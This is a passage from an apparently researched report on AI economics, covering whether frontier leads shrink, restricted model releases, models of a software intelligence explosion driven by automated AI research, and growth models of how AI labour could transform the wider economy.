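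They measure performance by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss is better. On the scaling law they use, a model trained with C operations has a loss of:

**L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. If both developers start with $1,000, or about 10²⁰ operations, the formula gives these results:

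| Year | Leader's spending, relative to the meek developer's | Meek model's loss above 1.7 | Leading model's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years. By year 10, the leader is spending 340,000 times as much, but its advantage is less than half what it was at the peak. People who only want to run models may catch up even sooner. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model someone can run on a fixed budget grows about ninefold a year, until they can afford the best model available.

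Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, quickly moved towards the best score of any model. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen.

The leader's lead in time can grow even as the gap in loss shrinks. In the paper's model, the meek developer needs until about year 19 to match what the leader achieved in year 10, a lag of more than nine years. The argument works only if the last small improvements in loss matter little, and the paper gives reasons to doubt this. Only a small share of text involves elementary arithmetic, so learning arithmetic barely lowers the average loss, even though it is a large gain in ability. In a contest, a slight advantage may also be enough to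 win nearly every time, although returns might diminish again as both sides approached perfect play.

The scaling law also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and data generated by other models can teach models abilities they would not learn from this text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result would hold for models trained in these ways. They also assume that all developers get the same algorithmic progress. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, as Kokotajlo imagined, the meek developer loses much of the improvement that was supposed to help it catch up.

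The argument is most convincing for ordinary tasks, such as summarising documents, that a cheap model may soon do as well as anyone needs. It offers little reassurance about the first AGI, because the predicted convergence takes years and a lead of a few months might be decisive long before then.

### Restricted releases

A developer can also withhold its best system from most people, however much they would pay. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 on safety grounds. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, after judging that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. Ordinary customers can use Astra for other work, but they can't unlock those capabilities by paying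 more.

Restrictions like these keep a dangerous ability away from many people who might misuse it, but they also concentrate it in the developer and the organisations it selects. Rivals also find a restricted model harder to imitate, because they cannot collect its answers and train their own models on them. A developer that restricts a model could therefore lengthen its lead even if its only motive was safety, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

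The protection lasts only until somebody releases an equally capable model without the restriction. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, defenders have roughly that long to find and fix weaknesses in their software. High running costs could give defenders more time against criminals who want to attack thousands of targets, but not against someone who needs to break into only one.

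## Whether AI labour speeds up AI research

A developer that withholds its AGI from customers can still use it for AI research. If the AGI finds a way to run on half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and all of them can look for the next improvement. The research might also make each copy better at its work. This feedback loop could speed up AI progress. If it is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any new chips, researchers call the result a software intelligence explosion.

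The loop can start with far fewer copies than it would take to change the wider economy. Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents would add less than 0.001% to the world's workforce, but they would expand a developer's research staff from 2,000 to 22,000. The developer wouldn't have to find customers or build robots, because research on AI software happens on computers it already controls. A high price is also less of an obstacle, since a developer that can't hire enough good researchers might pay ten times the normal wage to bring its next model forward by a month. However, running all 20,000 would use the developer's whole compute budget. A tenth of the budget would run 2,000, which would double its research staff.

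### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's estimate of three years from 20% to 100% automation came from a model that included this loop. Davidson guessed that training an AGI with the algorithms of the time would take about 10³⁶ operations, and that a ten-thousandth of that would be enough to train an AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In the model, developers get from the lower level to the higher by increasing "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. It grows when they spend more and when chips or software improve.

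In the model, AI automates tasks gradually. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in chip and software research. That research then goes faster, which makes effective compute grow faster too, so progress speeds up well before AI can do everything. People move to the tks that AI can't yet do, and those tasks hold down total output because plenty of work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.

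Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in three years means effective compute grows about twentyfold a year. The result depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody can measure in advance. At the same speed, a tenfold gap would take nine months to cross and a 100-million-fold gap would take six years. The model also assumed that AI would be cheap to run as soon as it could do a task, so it is a poor guide to what happens after a costly first AGI.

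### Returns to research after full automation

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson start from the point at which AI can already do every task in AI research. They explain the condition for an explosion with a simple example. Suppose a developer's chips can run one AGI, which writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AGIs. What happens next depends on how much harder the second doubling is:

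- If it takes three times as many papers, the two AGIs need three months to write all six. The third doubling takes four and a half months, and progress fizzles out.
- If it takes only one and a half times as many papers, the two AGIs need six weeks to write all three. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

The general condition uses a quantity called r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software "doubles" when the same chips can produce twice as much useful thinking. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed:

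**length of the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the last doubling**

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) if the first doubling took one month and r stayed constant.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
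| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

Even a fizzle could begin quickly. With r at 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months.

Eth and Davidson estimate r from past human research. They cite a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Their own guess for AI software is 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more and more hardware for experiments. In the table, that range runs from 85 years to about three months. This shows that an explosion is possible, but not that it is more likely than a fizzle. They expect r to fall eventually, since there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

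The number of copies determines how fast the process starts. Eth and Davidson expect enough chips for millions of automated researchers, which might shorten the doubling time for software from about six months to one or two. But they acknowledge that the first such systems might need so much thinking for each task that ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

Training could also slow the loop, because a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, they could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

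### Tadepalli's two conditions

Eth and Davidson treat research effort as a single total, an assumption Tadepalli rejects in his comparison of first-year students with Alec Radford. His October 2026 model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. If a new AI model writes better code with the same compute, that counts as a gain in efficiency, although most people would call it a gain in capability.

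For an explosion, AI's efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do must both improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose first that efficiency improves without limit but AI can do only half of the research tasks. The human researchers can all move to the other half, but they still limit total research output, however many AI copies are running. The table shows the most research that a fixed human staff could produce with unlimited AI labour, compared with what it could produce alone. The last column uses Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61.

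| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if tasks can't substitute for each other | Ceiling at Tadepalli's central value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Each ceiling is fixed until AI learns to do more of the tasks. If that happens too slowly, people become the bottleneck and progress slows.

Now suppose that AI can do nearly every task but never becomes more efficient, and that the available chips can run 500 human-equivalent researchers. A developer with 1,000 human researchers then has the equivalent of at most 1,500. If the AI learns more tasks, the same 500 must cover more kinds of work. Each discovery takes more effort than the last, so a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress. Tadepalli compares efficiency improvements to population growth, because they are the only way to get more AI researchers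 from the same chips.

He expresses both conditions as returns that must be greater than one:

**efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort**

**capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − elasticity) × growth rate of research effort)**

Efficiency returns are similar to Eth and Davidson's r. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table doubles when total research doubles.

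Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. He measures growth in research effort by the growth in AI companies' staff, which is 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He estimates from how long METR's tasks take people that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

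Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to see how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both conditions | | | 49% |

He warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs and is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. The estimates of efficiency growth he combines range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and this disagreement is the largest source of uncertainty in his result.

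Even if the central estimates are right, the acceleration would be slight at first. With returns of 1.07, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the one before. If the first took a month, ten doublings would take a little over eight months, compared with ten months at a steady pace.

The estimate for capability may be too high. It depends on how the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer, and only 15 of the tasks Tadepalli used took people more than four hours. When he includes all tasks longer than one hour, the work falls off much more slowly. With that slower rate, and his other central estimates unchanged, capability returns would be about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike tasks such as choosing a research direction.

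### A capable but costly first AGI

Suppose the first AGI can do nearly every research task, but at ten times the cost of a person. Its developer has 2,000 researchers and can spare enough compute for 1,000 human equivalents. Research effort then grows by only half, even though capability has risen about as far as it can. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the same chips can run 2,500 human equivalents after one year and nearly 16,000 after three. By then, AI does most of the research, and the feedback loop is much stronger than at the start.

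A high running cost therefore delays the loop. It does not change whether progress eventually accelerates, because that depends on the returns. If efficiency returns are below one, even a cheap AGI would produce only a burst of progress that gradually slows. (The model is only an approximation here, since it assumes that people always keep a small share of the tasks.)

The delay could be shorter than in this example. In Tadepalli's model, AI is equally efficient at every task it can do, but a real developer could use cheaper systems for routine coding and keep its AGI labour for other tasks.

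### Whether experiments run short of compute

Extra researchers are less useful if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model leaves out this problem because it counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and for training new models. A costly AGI would make the shortage worse because it would compete for the same chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, an AGI that costs $3,000 an hour uses 1,000 chip-hours every hour that could have gone to experiments.

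Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, abundant AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute, and an intelligence explosion is possible. If it is below one, fixed compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

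They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in total. Their method relies on the fact that compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If firms respond to a change in relative prices by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

- The first version counts all research compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes.
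- The second counts how many experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra labour would then be almost useless without more experiments.

The two versions differ because the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near the size of the latest model became more expensive, even though each unit of compute became cheaper.

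Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in their data, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The first estimate falls to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate compute prices differently.

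A few months earlier, Eth and Davidson had given several reasons to think researchers could work around a shortage of compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI systems doing the research could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Some kinds of research, such as improving the software around a model, need few large experiments.

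These replies are strongest if the size of a useful experiment stays fixed. If researchers always need to test ideas near the current frontier, better algorithms help less, because developers also use them to move the frontier forward. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a developer can run 1,000 times as many tests, but this is a one-time gain. Whitfill and Wu point out that small tests change the conditions for an explosion only if researchers keep getting better at learning from them.

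The shortage could reverse Tadepalli's central result. He measures research effort by staff numbers, but also reports a measure that includes compute for experiments. Including compute raises the growth rate of research effort from 0.86 to 1.15 a year. The same efficiency progress then gives returns of 0.80 instead of 1.07, which would mean a fizzle.

A shortage of training compute could be another obstacle. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of AI training between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If that pattern holds, better algorithms may be of little use until developers have enough chips to exploit them. But researchers may have found so many methods that work at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up, in which case they might find different ones if the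 chip supply stopped growing.

### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They follow it through three steps and multiply the strength of each:

**return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × extra capability from better software > 1**

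They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the effort going into them have roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5 points per unit of logarithmic growth in software efficiency. The product then exceeds one if each extra point of capability raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

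Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is equivalent to a 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

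The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the gain, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Making staff four times as productive also does not make research four times as fast if experiments take just as long. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold increase in labour raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

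The threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms are improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort grew at the same rate as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. Two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

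A two-year average may also understate a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think each point of capability now adds more to research than it used to, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their negative result for the present is therefore compatible with Tadepalli's near-even result, which is about what would happen as AI takes over more research tasks.

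*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to describe how AI improvements lead to further improvements. When the number is above one, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next. An outside observer might not notice when the number passed one. At 1.1, an improvement's effect would be only about 1.6 times as large after five generations, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. Progress can also be very fast when the number is below one, for example because developers are hiring more people, so speed alone is not evidence of an explosion.

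An acceleration might also stop early if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total falls by only about half, and further progress on that process would hardly reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues expect short accelerations of this kind, because AI is likely to be better at problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than at designing a new kind of model.

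### What developers report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models, but that no model can yet design and build its successor alone. Developers' figures on this trend are hard to compare because they measure different things.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. To calculate the share, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. The 26% is therefore a share of the kinds of work that staff do, which is close to what Tadepalli means by capability. He couldn't use it in his model because Anthropic has not published the individual categories or ratings.

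OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim describes how difficult a task AI can do, but not what share of OpenAI's research consists of such tasks or whether AI does them more cheaply than people.

An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, enough to pay an engineer for half a working day at $150 an hour. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. High spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure what the agents achieve.

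According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't necessarily more useful. Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, though choosing between options is easier than thinking of them.

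The most direct measure is the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of it. This is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work. Even if that work took no human time, Anthropic's staff could do only about 1.35 times as much as before (1 ÷ 0.74). To double their output in this way, AI would have to do half of the work, and experiments would have to speed up to match.

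No developer publishes how much compute its AI needs to do a given amount of research, the figure that would help most in applying Tadepalli's model. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to release related data, including how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

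## How quickly the wider economy changes

Most work outside AI research involves customers, buildings, laws and staff with settled habits, and employers have little reason to reorganize that work around an AI that costs more than a person.

### From helping workers to replacing them

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), treats the economy as a range of jobs in which doing one job better makes the others more valuable. A computer that takes over one job therefore replaces the people who did it but raises the value of everyone else's work.

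The effect on wages depends on how many jobs computers do. While computers are expensive, employers use them only in jobs where computers have the greatest advantage over people, and wages rise with the economy. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, wages can fall about as fast as computer prices, unless customers insist on human service. Growth speeds up because the supply of machine workers, unlike the human population, can expand as fast as demand.

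In the simplest version of the model, the economy's steady growth rate is:

**growth = (technology growth + h × population growth + m × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − k − m)**

The values h, m and k measure how strongly output responds to human labour, computers and other capital. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Under these assumptions, the economy grows by 4.3% a year. When machines can replace people, the 0.25 for human labour is added to the 0.02 for computers and growth rises to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

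Nearly all of that growth comes from falling computer prices. The formula would give 25% if prices halved every four years, and only 4.3% if they stopped falling, even with machines doing all the work. The 45% figure assumes that new machines and factories can start work instantly, which is optimistic, and that technology improves no faster in a booming economy, which is conservative. Some demand for human service would slow growth modestly. If human labour kept a fifth of its original weight, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

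Hanson also considers computers taking over jobs one after another. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. Computers could then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years if their price halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year. By Hanson's formulas, wages would fall by a fifth to a quarter in that time, while output per person more than doubled. People could still become richer if they owned enough of the machines.

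### One AGI and three jobs

In Hanson's model, machine intelligence has no date of invention, because computers improve gradually. But adoption can be gradual even if the ability arrives all at once. Suppose an AGI that can do any office job appears in year 0, an hour of its work costs $400, and that cost halves every year. The table shows when the cost falls to the level of human wages in two cases. In the first, every job takes the same amount of compute. In the second, legal work takes twice as much and answering customers' calls takes a sixteenth as much.

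| Job | Hourly wage | Cost parity, equal compute | AI's initial cost, unequal compute | Cost parity, unequal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent lawyer | $200 | 1 year | $800 | 2 years |
| Accountant | $50 | 3 years | $400 | 3 years |
| Call-centre worker | $12.50 | 5 years | $25 | 1 year |

If the three jobs need equal compute, AI undercuts the best-paid worker first and the worst-paid last. If they need different amounts, it undercuts the call-centre worker first, despite the low wage. An AGI that cost $10 an hour in year 0 would have undercut all three workers at once.

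The effect on output is more gradual than these dates imply. On the day AI matches the accountant's wage, replacing the accountant saves nothing. A year later it saves half the wage, and after three years it saves seven-eighths. Complementarity can make replacement happen sooner. If cheap legal and call-centre work made accountants twice as valuable, their wage would rise to $100 and AI would match it after two years instead of three.

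### When growth becomes explosive

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews growth models whose predictions range from a moderate acceleration to output that becomes infinite in finite time. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines when growth would become "explosive", defined as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year.

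They begin with a feedback loop between output and investment. Growth keeps accelerating if:

**β + λ/φ > 1**

The first term describes inputs that investment can expand. Doubling all of them multiplies output by 2 to the power β. The second term describes research and is estimated at 0.32 for the United States, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. With that estimate, the condition holds if β is above 0.68.

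Firms can currently invest in more machines but not in more people. With the labour share that Erdil and Besiroglu use elsewhere, β is about 0.3 and the sum is only 0.62. If AI can replace labour, investment can expand almost every input, which brings β close to 1 and the sum to about 1.3. Growth then accelerates until something else runs short.

This condition leaves out the cost of an AI worker, which is central to another of their arguments. Here technology stands still, and the economy simply invests in AI workers as it does in machinery. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

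**cost of building one AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)**

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. If s is 20%, the limit is about $15,000. In this model, a tenfold increase in the cost cuts growth about fivefold:

| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly growth if the economy invests 20% of output |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $1.5 million | 1.2% |

These rates ignore wear and tear on equipment, so the lower rows are too optimistic. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware matching a human brain costs about $15,000, assuming a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, the cost is $150,000, and they think explosive growth is unlikely at current hardware prices.

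Even the $15,000 figure looks low. They assume a $30,000 chip that uses $30,000 of electricity over three years. By those figures, the hardware for one worker costs about $36,000, which would give growth of 16%. Physical work would cost more because it also requires a robot, and they put an industrial robot at around $100,000. An AI worker with a $15,000 brain and a $100,000 body would give growth of about 7%, although mass production could make robots much cheaper. Greenblatt's expert-level AGI, at $3,000 an hour, would cost $6 million for 2,000 hours of work, far more than the highest cost in the table.

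The level of AI's cost matters in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, while the rate at which the cost falls matters in Hanson's. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that doubling both workers and capital doubles output, so an economy with cheap AI can keep growing quickly even if prices stay constant. Hanson assumes that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, so growth soon slows unless computers keep getting cheaper.

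### Tasks that stay human

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that growth may depend more on what is essential but hard to improve than on what an economy does well. People might keep doing some tasks because AI can't do them, because the law forbids AI from doing them, or because customers prefer a person. Chess fans, for example, still pay to watch human players.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much such tasks would limit output if AI labour were unlimited everywhere else. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

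| Tasks that stay human | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million times | 36,000 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 1 million times | 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 4,100 times | 128 times | 8 times |

Even in the most restrictive case, output can grow eightfold. Whether that counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Growth would average about 30% a year over eight years, but only 11% over twenty. The enormous numbers on the left deserve little trust, because they apply a formula far outside the range of economies in which anyone has measured the elasticity.

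They also assume unlimited AI labour, which an expensive AGI would not provide. In the same model, suppose people must still do 10% of tasks, the elasticity is 0.5, and people can move freely to the tasks where they are most useful. Unlimited AI labour would then raise output 100-fold. If AI added as much labour as the existing workforce, output would double. AI labour equal to ten times the workforce would raise output 11-fold, and a hundred times would raise it 55-fold.

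Tasks that only humans can do hardly matter until AI labour outnumbers human labour by about nine to one. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. If an AGI needed that much hardware per worker, the supply of copies would run out long before the supply of tasks they could do.

Physical work might take decades to automate, even if office work were automated quickly. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the transition would take that long. They find it plausible that full automation would require up to ten billion times as much training compute as AI's first noticeable economic effects, but they expect growing investment and efficiency to close even that gap within 30 to 40 years.

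The last tasks to be automated also have the largest effect. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 80% of tasks raises the ceiling on output to 25 times its old level, and automating the next 10% raises it to 100 times the old level. Growth could therefore be unremarkable for most of a long transition and explosive near the end. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds something similar in a model where AI needs data to learn new tasks. In that model, the human share of tasks always shrinks slowly in the long run, but growth becomes explosive once capital accumulates.

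On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempts to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers carried machines and blueprints abroad despite export bans, until the government gave up. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the incentives to adopt AI to be at least as strong, and falling costs to make any ban harder to enforce. The comparison is better evidence about export bans than about domestic rules. A rule that a human doctor must sign a prescription is easier to enforce, because hospitals and pharmacies operate in the open.

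Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about 100 times as much built-up land and 1,000 times as much energy, so neither would prevent a burst of growth. At 30% a year, output takes nearly 18 years to grow 100-fold. They consider nine objections and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Several might still do so, and the two researchers put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AGI arrives by then.

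### Automation and investment together

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, links investment in AI to the tasks AI can automate, and links that automation to output, part of which pays for more AI. It applies the accounting rule to each task separately.

In GATE, the compute each AI worker needs rises steeply with the difficulty of the task. It rises further if the task calls for a larger training run than anyone has completed, because the model must then use extra inference to make up the difference. For example, if extra inference replaced training one for one, a task needing 100 times the largest existing training run would take 100 times the minimum compute to perform. Beyond some limit, extra inference can't make up the difference, and humans continue to do the task. GATE therefore allows for an AI that can do a job but only at a very high price, which falls as developers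 train larger models.

The speed of automation in GATE depends mainly on the "FLOP gap", which is how much more compute is needed for full automation than for automation to start to matter. A larger gap means a slower takeoff, as in Davidson's 2023 model, and can make automation in GATE take decades.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, and attributes this to the value of automating work for which people earn about $50 trillion a year. The $725 billion that four of the largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026 is less than 3% of the $25 trillion. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* notes that most of the spending in the model comes before AI produces much output, because investors anticipate the returns.

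The model differs from reality partly because of its assumptions. In GATE, a benevolent planner chooses all investment and, by default, knows that full automation is coming, whereas real investors compete with one another and don't know this. Epoch AI warns that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative lessons. Its estimates may also be too conservative, since it leaves out AI's contribution to technology outside computing. In a review, Greenblatt objected that its assumptions effectively ignore AI that is faster or better than people.

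Investors' actual spending on AI implies a smaller change. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that this spending is consistent with 5 to 58 percentage points of extra cumulative output growth by 2030, and with long-term growth of about 7% a year. Investors could be wrong in either direction, but 7% is far below the threshold for explosive growth.

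*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the feedback within AI research to the wider economy. In the model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Software research could therefore contribute to an acceleration even if its returns were too weak to sustain one alone, because better chips and a larger economy would also contribute.

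In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a "singularity" within six years. Output in the model becomes infinite at that point, so the model must have stopped describing reality some time before. The crucial assumption is that all software research is automated. If an AGI could do all of that research but only a few thousand copies could run, people would still do much of it, and the six years would start later.

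### A forecast that required low cost

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made low running cost a condition of their forecast. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that does most human work for less than $25 an hour, including physical work. An expensive superhuman system would not count. They multiplied the odds of ten steps, each conditional on the steps before it:

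| Requirement by 2043 | Odds |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
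| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Low running costs are the least likely step, but the total would be only 2.5% even if they were certain. Robots and growth in chip production matter less for an AGI that does only cognitive work at any price. Removing those steps too raises the total to about 9%, but this figure is rough because the odds of the remaining steps depend on the steps removed.

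The 16% combines a guess about how much compute AGI needs with a hardware forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the human brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure Erdil and Besiroglu use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it 80% likely that AGI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, so the low end of their range for AGI was about 10¹⁶ operations a second.

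Current systems use much less compute than the brain estimate on tasks they can do. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-5's compute per token and METR's token counts, GPT-5 completes software tasks with the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second over the time a person would take. The low end of the brain estimate is still nearly 60 times the upper figure. This is strong evidence against using the brain estimate for ordinary tasks, but weaker evidence about an AGI, which might need far more compute for the tasks GPT-5 could not finish.

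Their hardware forecast looks better. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years, and at the recent rate of 1.3-fold a year it would improve about 50-fold. But better algorithms have cut the cost of a fixed task by roughly a factor of three each year, which matters much more than hardware over 15 years.

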